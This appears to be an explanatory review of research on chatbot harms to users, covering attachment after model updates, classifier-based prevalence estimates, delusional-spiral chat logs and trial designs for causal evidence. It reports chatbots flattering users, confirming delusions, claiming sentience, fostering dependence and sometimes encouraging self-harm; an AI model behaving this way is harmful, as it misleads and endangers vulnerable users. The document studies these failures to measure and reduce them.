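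*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, who analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two major chatbot updates. In February 2023 the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after an Italian regulator raised concerns about children. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than its predecessor. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

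Among the posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas notes that these terms are not diagnoses and that Reddit users are not typical of all users. People who are upset also have more reason to post, so the percentages may exaggerate how much the average user's mood changed. The same sampling problem arises when a chatbot seems to drift because different people are using it.

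*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, found that some users write instructions to preserve their AI companion's behaviour when a new model disrupts it. An update meant to correct a model's behaviour may therefore work least well for the users most attached to their companion.

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, report that no platform has deliberately designed how users' relationships with chatbots end. They expect more of these relationships to end as new laws require companies to protect vulnerable users. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports that a researcher who studied the removal of GPT-4o suggests optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship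 over to the next model.

Keeping the old model available as an option would spare people a sudden loss, but if that model was sycophantic, its most attached users would continue to receive the flattery that the company wanted to correct. Carrying over the companion's name, memories and tone while reducing only the flattery might be a better compromise, though the flattery may be what some users miss.

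## What conversation records reveal about harm

The Reddit posts about GPT-5 came from people who chose to write about their chatbot in public. The company that runs a chatbot has a much fuller source in its conversation records, which include people who would never post or answer a survey. It can use these records to estimate how often its chatbot flatters users, or how often users write that they can't cope without the chatbot, but it is much harder to learn from them what happened to anyone afterwards.

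### From conversations to percentages

Nobody can read millions of chats, so companies have other models classify them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, describe how they did this at Anthropic with 1,499,397 conversations. They drew the sample at random from one week of consumer traffic on Claude.ai in December 2025, so that the rates in the sample would reflect that week's traffic as a whole. The analysis had four steps:

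1. A small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. It kept 110,233, or about 7%.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" on seven scales.
3. Opus 4.5 also wrote short descriptions of what the user and the chatbot had done.
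4. A program grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group with illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations. The researchers read these summaries and not the chats.

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 other conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 labels. Opus 4.5 chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% is weaker evidence of accuracy, because on a four-level scale a classifier that rated everything "mild" would also be within one level of every label except "severe". In a separate check, the screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three main scales.

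Fifty conversations are also too few to show how often Opus 4.5 wrongly rates a conversation "severe", which matters most when severe cases are rare. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1% of the 110,233 conversations, it would add about 1,100 false cases to a scale. The study's most common severe problem had only about 1,140 cases. Some mistakes are visible in the summaries. For example, the scale for users who treat the chatbot as an authority also picked up users who made the chatbot call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues warn that their rates are not precise.

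### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for "disempowerment", which they define as having inaccurate beliefs, or making value judgements or taking actions that don't match one's own values. The table combines their results with the rounded rates in Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Problem | What counts as severe potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
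|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted belief | The chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 0.048% of conversations |
| Distorted value judgement | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Distorted action | The user hands over many decisions and actions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

Mild ratings were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations, depending on the problem. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

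Claude distorted users' beliefs mostly by agreeing with them, and rarely by inventing facts. In some severe cases, it answered users' suspicions of surveillance or claims of a divine mission with words such as "CONFIRMED". The distorted beliefs were most often about what somebody else thought or felt. In conversations about value judgements, Claude often called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side. In conversations about actions, it wrote complete messages for users to send. Users usually asked for these answers and seldom objected to them.

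The other four scales measured circumstances that might make disempowerment more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, severe attachment in 1 in 1,200, severe reliance in 1 in 2,500 and extreme deference to the chatbot in 1 in 3,900. Conversations rated higher on these scales generally also had more potential for disempowerment.

In one group of conversations with moderate reliance, users kept asking "are you sure?" after promising to stop, and many admitted that they couldn't help it. These conversations are especially relevant to user dependence because they show failed attempts to cut down as they happened, which few other studies have recorded. They don't establish what harm the habit caused the users.

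The study provides less evidence about whether people lose independent judgement. Sharma and colleagues deliberately measure what happens in a situation rather than what a person is able to do, so their results can't distinguish a single mistake from a lost ability.

### Potential harm and actual harm

A rating of "severe potential" means a conversation could lead to harm. Sharma and colleagues compare such a conversation to a visit to the doctor, where the patient depends on the doctor's knowledge and access to medicines. The visit has potential for disempowerment even if the doctor acts entirely in the patient's interest.

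Two of the groups they found show how much the potential for harm can differ from actual harm. In one, Claude agreed with users that their spouses were abusive. Some of those spouses presumably were, in which case Claude was right and may have helped someone to leave. Like Claude, Opus 4.5 had only the user's account to go on. In the other, users had Claude write complete news articles to publish online. This counted as moderate potential for distorted action because the users had handed over the whole task, but it is hard to see how doing so harmed them.

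For stronger evidence, the researchers searched the moderate and severe cases for signs that harm had followed. Some users had apparently cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of a false belief that Claude had supported. Others had sent a message that Claude drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". These cases are in the last column of the table.

Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably lower bounds, because people who regret something may never return to tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but false alarms could matter just as much. Two in every 10,000 conversations would account for the entire rate of distorted action, and the researchers had only a handful of real examples to check these classifiers against. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious ones when they searched a larger dataset.

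### Ratings and regret

Claude.ai users can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which shares its text with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifiers on more than 500,000 of these conversations. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems.

The share of positive ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or judgement. It stayed above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it, as one would expect if they still held the belief. Complaints are therefore a poor way to find this kind of harm.

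The lower ratings after regret are less informative than they appear. The classifier identified distorted actions partly by expressions of regret, and people who have just written that they regret following Claude's advice tend to give it a thumbs-down. The result for value judgements is the weakest, because the researchers never found a clear example to check that classifier against.

The researchers also tested whether training would reward disempowering replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited such replies, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and picked the best using a preference model, which scores replies during training according to what people are likely to prefer. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random. This preference model therefore did not favor disempowering replies, as users appear to, but it did not discourage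 them either.

### A rise without a known cause

Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, so the researchers could use them to look for a trend. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers applied the same classifier to the whole period, so a change of classifier can't explain the rise.

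Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out around the time of the sharp increase. But the share climbed over several months instead of jumping on the release date, which suggests that the new models were at most part of the cause. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. If so, the increase may be due more to users than to the models.

Users brought up high-risk topics, such as relationships, more often as the year went on. This shift can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those topics. People may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles.

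Or the change may lie in which conversations people rate. Suppose that users rate 10,000 conversations in January, of which 4,000 are complaints about bad code and 300 have potential for disempowerment. That is 3%. By June the model codes better and the complaints fall to 2,000, while everything else stays the same. The 300 conversations are now 3.75% of 8,000, a rise of a quarter, although no user is any worse off. (These numbers are invented.)

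Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Sending the same stored messages to the old and new models would show whether the models had changed, but not whether the users had.

### Counting conversations and counting people

The study treated every conversation separately, so its rate of 1 in 1,300 conversations can't be used to work out how many people are affected. Suppose a million people each have ten conversations a week. About 7,700 of the ten million conversations would then have severe potential for distorted belief. They might come from 7,700 people with one such conversation each, or from 770 people whose conversations were all like that. The second case would be much more worrying if the harm is cumulative.

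For the same reason, it could miss harm that accumulates over many short sessions, each of which Opus 4.5 might rate "mild" or "none". Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. It suggests studying users instead of conversations.

OpenAI has published estimates for users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), from October of that year, gives the following figures.

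| Sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (also counts suicidal thoughts and implicit signs) |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be at least 1.2 million people and 0.07% at least 560,000. These numbers can't be added together, because one person may show several of the signs.

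A weekly figure also doesn't measure how long each person is affected. Over a year, heightened attachment could affect anywhere from 0.15% of users, if the same people showed it every week, to nearly 8% (52 × 0.15%), if they were different people every week. The smaller group would be more likely to include people who are dependent, since their attachment would have lasted all year.

The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused any of these problems. Some people have psychosis or suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot, and ChatGPT has so many users that some of these people will write to it about their problems. People do have to use ChatGPT to become attached to it, but that attachment isn't necessarily harmful.

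Comparing OpenAI's 0.15% with Anthropic's 1 in 1,200, which is about 0.08%, would not show which chatbot creates more attachment. OpenAI counted users in a week, Anthropic counted conversations, and the companies defined attachment differently.

OpenAI calls its figures initial and warns that later measurements may not be comparable. It also estimated that a model update had cut unsatisfactory replies to emotionally reliant users by about 80% in real traffic, but this figure does not measure how many users are attached.

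### Nineteen people who reported harm

Random samples contain few severe cases, and researchers often learn little about them. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) instead collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, had suffered psychological harm from using a chatbot. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group for such users. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

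The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient". A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored each message from 0 to 10 for how well a code fitted it, and scores above a set threshold counted as the code being present. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels agreed with the researchers' majority view nearly as well as the researchers agreed with one another (kappa 0.57, compared with 0.61 among the researchers). Agreement varied a good deal between codes and was barely better than chance on whether the chatbot had misrepresented its own abilities.

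More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained sycophancy, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. In 21.2% of their messages, chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long on average as after other messages.

The chatbot responded inconsistently to users in crisis. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 10%. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged users' violent thoughts, 17% and 33%. The lower figure may be a mistake, since 16.7% is also the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

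These logs are good evidence of what such conversations can contain, and of failures that a company should fix however rare they are. They can't show how common the failures are, because the participants volunteered. Every log contains delusions because the researchers left out logs without them. Moore and colleagues say that their codes describe these cases and can't be used to distinguish delusional chats from others. For that, they would need logs from people who used chatbots just as heavily and came to no harm, since those chatbots may have been sycophantic too.

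The link between romance and long conversations has a similar weakness. A chatbot's declaration of love may keep someone talking, but someone already in love with a chatbot will also talk to it for longer and receive more such declarations.

| Study | Sample | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million random Claude.ai conversations from one week | Roughly how often risky conversations occur on Claude.ai | How many people they involve, and how many of them come to harm |
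| OpenAI | ChatGPT users active in a week | Roughly how many users show certain signs | How long the signs last, and whether ChatGPT caused them |
| Moore and colleagues | 19 people who reported harm | What happens in severe cases | How common such cases are, and how they differ from harmless heavy use |

### False alarms

Suppose a company wants to find the users who are unhealthily attached to its chatbot. Of its million users, 1,500 (0.15%) are affected. Its classifier flags 90% of affected users (its sensitivity) and leaves 99% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

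The classifier flags 1,350 of the 1,500 affected users. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500, which is 9,985 people. Only about 12% of the 11,335 users it flags are affected, because there are so many more unaffected users. OpenAI makes the same point about rare diseases, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

In a study by Moore and colleagues, two of the researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of 133 for violence. The 51 false alarms about violence were a tiny fraction of all the messages but 38% of the violence flags. These logs came from people in serious trouble. Ordinary users express violent thoughts less often, so among their messages, a larger share of the same classifier's violence flags would be wrong.

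If the company only wants to know how many users are affected, it can correct for the errors:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In the example, the flagged share is 1.1335%, more than seven times the true figure. The formula gives (1.1335 − 1) / (90 − 1) = 0.0015, or 0.15%, which matches the true figure exactly. The company can estimate the total without knowing which 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users were flagged correctly.

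To suspend accounts or alert families, the company needs to know which users are affected, and no formula can identify them. It could run a second check on the flagged users. If that check had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, 1,215 affected and about 500 unaffected users would remain flagged, so 71% of the flags would be right. In practice, the mistakes would probably overlap. For example, both checks might well wrongly flag a novelist who is writing a love story with the chatbot.

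The correction works only if the company knows its error rates very accurately. Suppose the true rate is 0.15% and the company believes that the specificity is 99%. If the specificity is really 99.1%, the formula gives 0.04%, and if it is really 98.9%, the formula gives 0.26%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point can make a problem look about a quarter of its true size or nearly twice as large. OpenAI gives no error rates with its estimates, and cautions that small differences in measurement can change the estimates significantly.

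A more reliable method is to have people check a random sample of the flags. If they check 1,000 and find that 12% are correct, the company can estimate that about 1,360 of the 11,335 flagged users are affected. It then divides by the sensitivity of 0.9 to account for affected users the classifier missed, which gives about 1,510. With sampling error, this estimate would typically fall between about 0.13% and 0.18% of all users.

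Sensitivity is harder to check. In this example, only one unflagged user in about 6,600 is affected, so reviewers would have to examine thousands of harmless accounts to find one missed case. Developers often measure sensitivity instead on artificial or hand-picked cases, which may be easier to recognise than real ones.

False alarms can also hide a trend. If the number of affected users doubled from 1,500 to 3,000, the number of flags would rise only 12%, from 11,335 to 12,670. A manager looking at the raw count might mistake this for normal variation. The company can detect the doubling if its error rates stay constant, but a small change in what harmless users write about could produce just as many extra flags.

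Moore and colleagues recommend using their tool only to produce broad statistics or to select messages for people to read. *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution* (Skumanich and Kim, 2026) similarly proposes that people interpret aggregate signals of how users work with AI, and that companies not use these signals for automatic enforcement.

### Risk factors and outcomes

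Even a perfect classifier would detect only patterns in text. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a paper from Microsoft, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should accept this limit. They look for eight chatbot behaviors that could plausibly contribute to psychological harm, rather than for the harm itself. These include claiming to have emotions, asking the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, and presenting itself as better than human company.

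Their best detector needs only the chatbot's replies. An inexpensive classifier selects suspicious ones, and a large language model checks them. On a test set labelled by one person, 86% of the detector's flags were right and it found 76% of the cases, averaged over the eight behaviours. In a sample of ordinary conversations, the classifier cut calls to the large model by 97%, which would make the detector cheap enough to run on a great deal of traffic.

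Akpinar and colleagues also applied the detector to 6,237 chatbot replies to the people Moore and colleagues studied. It flagged 14.9% of them, compared with 1.5% of replies in the ordinary conversations. This provides a rough version of the comparison that the original study lacked, because the ordinary conversations were with older models and covered other topics. The 1.5% is also puzzling. The detector is supposed to flag only replies that the large model also flags, but the large model on its own flagged only 0.4% of the same replies.

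In the harmed users' conversations, the flags came in clusters. When a reply contained one of the behaviours, the next reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as an average reply to contain it too, depending on the behaviour. Akpinar and colleagues take this as support for adding up flags over time.

A behaviour can cluster in certain conversations without becoming more frequent as they go on. Suppose a chatbot claims to have emotions in 20% of its replies in one conversation out of ten, and never in the other nine. If the conversations are equally long, the overall rate is 2%. After one such reply, the chance of another is 20%, ten times the average, even though the rate doesn't rise during any conversation. To detect a rise, researchers would have to compare early and late replies to the same user.

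The more basic objection is that nobody has shown which of these patterns lead to harm. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that a flag is not evidence that any particular user has been harmed, and that researchers still need to compare the patterns with independent measurements of how users are doing. Until someone links the records to outcomes such as users' health, a falling number of flags is also hard to interpret. A company could train its chatbot never to claim emotions, and the count would drop whether or not users became less dependent.

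A list of risk factors can also leave out the behaviour that matters. The detector would never flag the reassurance that the woman receives every night, because it contains none of the eight factors. The chatbot claims no feelings, never asks her to stay and doesn't promise to agree with her whatever happens.

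## Study designs that can show the chatbot caused a change

Suppose a survey finds that people who talk to chatbots a lot are lonelier than people who don't. Loneliness may have led them to the chatbot, the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or both. Something else, such as losing a job, may have given them more time to chat and fewer people to see. A single survey can't separate these explanations, even if a classifier labels every conversation correctly, because each could produce the same correlation.

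To find out what the chatbot caused, researchers have to estimate how the same people would have fared without it or with a different version. Five study designs allow them to do this.

| Design | Comparison | Main bias | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel (the same people answer repeated surveys) | Later answers with what earlier answers would predict | Events between surveys that affect both chatbot use and loneliness | Anyone who can recruit people |
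| Randomised trial | People assigned to a chatbot with people assigned to something else | Participants know what they are doing and that researchers are watching | Universities or companies |
| Holdout group | Users who stay on the old version with users who get the update | Users who notice and switch to another product | Only the provider |
| Staggered release | Users who have the update with users still waiting for it | Harms that develop more slowly than the release | The provider, or outsiders who know the release dates |
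| Randomly assigned pause | People who stop for a while with people who carry on | Only people willing to stop take part | Universities or companies |

### Asking the same people again

A panel relies on the order of events. Researchers fit an equation such as

loneliness now = *a* + *b* × earlier loneliness + *c* × earlier chatbot use

and a second one that predicts chatbot use in the same way. If *c* is above zero, heavier users became lonelier than their earlier loneliness alone would predict.

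Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tested over 12 months whether loneliness predicts later chatbot use and whether chatbot use predicts later loneliness. Their 2,149 participants came from four English-speaking countries and answered up to four surveys (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who increased their use also tended to feel more isolated at the next survey.

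However, this measure of isolation was a single question. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still later used chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer predicted a loss of connection. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore stronger than the evidence for the reverse. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory.

Researchers can also mistake the cause of a change when a panel study correctly shows the order of events. A man might lose his job in March, start talking to a chatbot the same week, and feel lonely only in July, when his former colleagues have stopped calling. His chatbot use came before his loneliness, but the lost job caused both. Folk and Dunn asked about several major events, such as breakups and moves, but no survey can cover everything that happens to people.

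The order of events is even weaker evidence that chatbot use changed well-being in the Character.AI panel by Zhang and colleagues, because people's use at the start had no significant direct association with their well-being a year later.

### Assigning people to a chatbot

Random assignment rules out the possibility that the change led people to use the chatbot, because chance determines who uses it. If the groups are large enough, about the same number of people in each will lose their jobs.

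Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, describe a French study that is one of the largest such trials of loneliness so far. They asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other group carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives than the other group, and they ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the study tracked 12,365 people and that the AI group rated the conversations as pleasant.

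This is good evidence that the daily task made people lonelier, but the chatbot was only part of the task. The researchers also asked people to talk about their feelings and concerns every day, and doing that for a month might lower someone's mood even if they wrote in a diary instead. Fréget and colleagues list rumination as a possible mechanism in their *Pre-Analysis Plan*. They planned a trial large enough to detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations, so a statistically significant effect could still be small.

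A diary group would help to separate the chatbot's effect from that of daily reflection. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) included one in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, the student texting study mentioned earlier. For two weeks, 296 students either texted a chatbot, texted another student or wrote a short journal entry. Only those who texted another student were less lonely afterwards, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*.

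In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) compared people who used the companion app Replika for three weeks with a group that played word games, and found no significant effect on social health. In *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, Hedrih (2025) describes a Chinese study of severely lonely students in which loneliness fell more over five months among Replika users than among students who received standard psychological support.

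These results conflict less than they seem to, because the comparison groups did different things. A chatbot could be worse for loneliness than a fellow student and still better than a university's usual support. A developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot needs a trial that compares them.

### Taking the chatbot away

People who have never used a chatbot are getting harder to find, so researchers can instead ask users to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 American ChatGPT users give up AI assistants, 306 for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites.

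Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (*p* = 0.028). The two-week group also saw more people in person, though the researchers found no significant effect on mood or general well-being. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Some wrote that during the pause they asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from an AI. This suggests that a chatbot can displace human contact even when people don't use it for companionship.

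The loneliness result is barely significant. With this study's precision, an estimated effect had to be at least about 0.09 standard deviations to be significant, so if the true effect is 0.05, only an overestimate could have reached significance.

Participants also knew which group they were in. Two weeks after the pause, the two-week group said they were using AI less than the others. But the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference in use. The records may have come from too few people to detect a real difference. Or participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, in which case they may have done the same when asked about loneliness.

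A pause measures the effect of stopping, so it can miss harms that remain after people stop. If a woman has lost a friendship because of two years of nightly chats, two weeks without the chatbot probably won't restore it. The study also included only people who would stop for $40 a week, which probably left out some of those who needed ChatGPT most.

The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* describes a study that puts each participant through four phases: normal use, a block that they can bypass, a full block, and normal use again. Comparing each participant with themselves removes stable differences between people, though participants may get better at the study's thinking tasks with practice. With the block that people can bypass, researchers could count how often someone tries to stay away and fails.

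### Keeping some users on the old version

A company can test an update without recruiting participants. Before the release, it randomly assigns 1% of users to a holdout group that stays on the old version for six months. It compares this group with a random sample of users who got the update. The A/B test of the GPT-4o update also compared two versions, but it was brief and measured mainly whether users liked the new one.

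Mitchell and colleagues compare three sources of long-term evidence:

- Controlled trials can isolate a cause, but people drop out, may behave differently when researchers observe them, and usually take part for only a few weeks.
- Field studies cover natural use by many kinds of people, but they can't establish causes, and companies hold most of the data.
- Simulations with artificial users expose nobody to harm, but they become unrealistic over long periods and can't reveal risks that are absent from the model's training data.

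There is a case for combining these methods. A holdout group already has many of the strengths of both trials and field studies, because the company randomly assigns people a version of the chatbot but they use it as they like. Its main drawback is that only the company can run it, and the company can withhold an unwelcome result.

If six months is too long to withhold an update, the company can stagger the release, for example by giving the update to a random quarter of users at the start of each month. Users who are still waiting serve as the comparison group. The last quarter gets the update after three months, which leaves no comparison group, so this design would miss a harm that takes six months to develop.

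Companies often release an update country by country instead of at random. Researchers can then take the change in a country that has the update and subtract the change in one that doesn't. Suppose the average dependence score rises from 20 to 24 in Canada after an update, and from 30 to 31 in France, which doesn't have it yet. The estimated effect is 4 − 1 = 3 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the scores would have changed equally in both countries without the update. A hard winter in Canada could make that assumption false.

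Outsiders can use the same method if they know the release dates and have their own data on users. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) uses social media data in its quasi-experiments, which compare groups that were not randomly assigned.

### Linking chats to health records

A company's records don't show whether a user later went to hospital. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) proposes that clinicians report suspected cases of harm from chatbots and invite the patients to donate their transcripts. With the patients' consent, researchers would link the transcripts to health records of hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm.

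One argument for using health records is that nobody can reliably judge a person's mental state from a transcript. Two users can write similar things in very different states, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. Health records also don't depend on what users think of their chatbot, so they are useful for studying people who are content with it but whose mental health is getting worse.

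Besides suspected cases, researchers would need transcripts from similar people who stayed well, as with the 19 chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied. The direction of causation would again be unclear, because someone who is becoming manic sleeps less and may chat all night. A surge of messages before a hospital admission may therefore be an early symptom of the illness rather than its cause.

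Morrin and colleagues therefore also propose supervised experiments with volunteers from the same pool. These could compare, for example, more and less sycophantic settings, or different ways of ending a worrying conversation. After each conversation, researchers could ask volunteers how certain they are of their beliefs, whether they would consider contrary evidence and how strongly they want to continue. They could then track the volunteers' sleep that night. Such experiments can establish causes, but only for mild effects, because it would be wrong to provoke psychosis on purpose.

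A company could combine the two approaches by inviting users in both its holdout group and its updated group to link their health records. The company would still assign the update at random, and the outcomes would come from outside the chat. The records would need strong protection, and Morrin and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible, storing names separately and allowing access only in secure research environments.

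### How many people a study needs

By convention, researchers often choose a sample that gives them an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size (the power), and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect (the significance level). For the difference between two averages, the number of people in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. To detect a difference of 2 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25, a study needs 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 4 = 2,450 people per group. If 15% drop out, it has to start with 2,450 / 0.85, or about 2,900.

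A study needs four times as many people to detect a difference half as large, and the effects of everyday technology on well-being may be small. PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You Happier* (2025) describes a study in which giving up Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations and giving up Instagram improved it by 0.041. Detecting an effect of 0.041 standard deviations takes about 9,300 people per group.

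Researchers need fewer participants if they also measure everyone at the start. If the first and last scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first removes 0.7², or 49%, of the variance in the last. The study then needs about 1,250 people per group to detect a 2-point difference, instead of 2,450.

Rare outcomes take far more people. If an update raises the share of affected users from 0.15% to 0.20%, the formula becomes

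*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

With *p*₁ = 0.0015 and *p*₂ = 0.0020, this gives about 110,000 people per group, or 220,000 in total. In the Instagram study, 2.6 million invitations produced 15,585 people for the main analysis. At that rate, researchers would have to send about 37 million invitations to get 220,000 participants. OpenAI would need only about one in 5,500 of ChatGPT's weekly users, so in practice such a study needs the provider's cooperation.

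A study with 110,000 people per group is large enough only if the researchers know exactly who is affected. They might instead rely on the classifier from the earlier example, which finds 90% of affected users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The share of flagged users would then rise only from 1.13% to 1.18%, and the study would need about 900,000 people per group.

### A six-month study of one update

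Imagine a company wants to release an update that makes its chatbot remember much more about each user. It doesn't know whether the update will make people more dependent on the chatbot. A university team runs a study with the company, which agrees in advance that the team may publish any result.

Before anyone gets the update, the team publishes its planned analysis, its main outcome (the score on a dependence questionnaire after 26 weeks) and the difference it would consider harmful (a rise of 2 points). Without such a plan, the team could measure 20 things and report whichever came out worst. Even if the update had no effect, the chance that at least one of 20 independent results would be significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

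Fréget and colleagues dealt with this problem by sorting their outcomes into three families in advance and correcting for the number of tests in each. A published plan also lets readers notice departures from it. Zhao and colleagues had planned to compare only the first and last surveys in their pause study, but their main analysis used all of them. They disclosed the change and reported that an analysis closer to the plan gave similar estimates.

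The company then assigns users at random to the update or the old version. It follows at least 110,000 users in each group through its records, and the university team invites some of them to answer surveys until 2,900 in each group have volunteered.

| Week | What the team measures |
|---|---|
| 0 (before the update) | Dependence, loneliness, sleep, time with other people, use of other chatbots, and an unaided test of judgement |
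| 1 | Opinion of the chatbot, wish to keep using it, and any serious incidents |
| 4 | Dependence, loneliness and time with other people |
| 12 | The same as in week 4, and a new unaided test of equal difficulty |
| 26 | Everything from week 0, again with new test questions, and a one-week pause for those willing to try it |

An obvious fault may show up in the first week. The week 4 results can be compared with those of earlier trials, many of which ended at about that point. Six months is long for a trial of this kind, but *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a six-month randomised trial of an AI mental health app with 1,964 Mexican women.

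The team also has to choose in advance which vulnerable users to examine separately. In AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, Fang, who led the ChatGPT trial with OpenAI, suggests screening for severe loneliness or depression. The team could also examine people with few social contacts, because a study described in ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) suggests that AI companions may make them lonelier. If such users are 10% of the volunteers, each group has only 290 of them at the start and about 246 at the end. The study could then reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more among them, so the team should recruit extra vulnerable users.

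An independent board reviews the results during the study and can stop it. If the board tested for harm at the 5% level four times, the chance of a false alarm could reach 19%. It therefore uses a much stricter level, such as 0.1%, in weeks 1, 4 and 12, and keeps the 5% level for week 26. These levels apply only to differences between averages. If the new version encourages someone to harm themselves, the company should fix it at once, without waiting for a significant result.

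### Dropout, other chatbots and further updates

A dropout rate of 15% over six months is optimistic. The pause study lost 20% of its participants in about three weeks, and more than half of Folk and Dunn's panel missed at least one survey. With 40% dropout, the model study would need to start with about 4,100 people per group.

Recruiting more people doesn't correct the bias that arises when different kinds of people leave each group. In the pause study, 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were mostly sociable and busy, those who remained would be lonelier on average, and the pause would seem to have reduced loneliness even if it had no effect.

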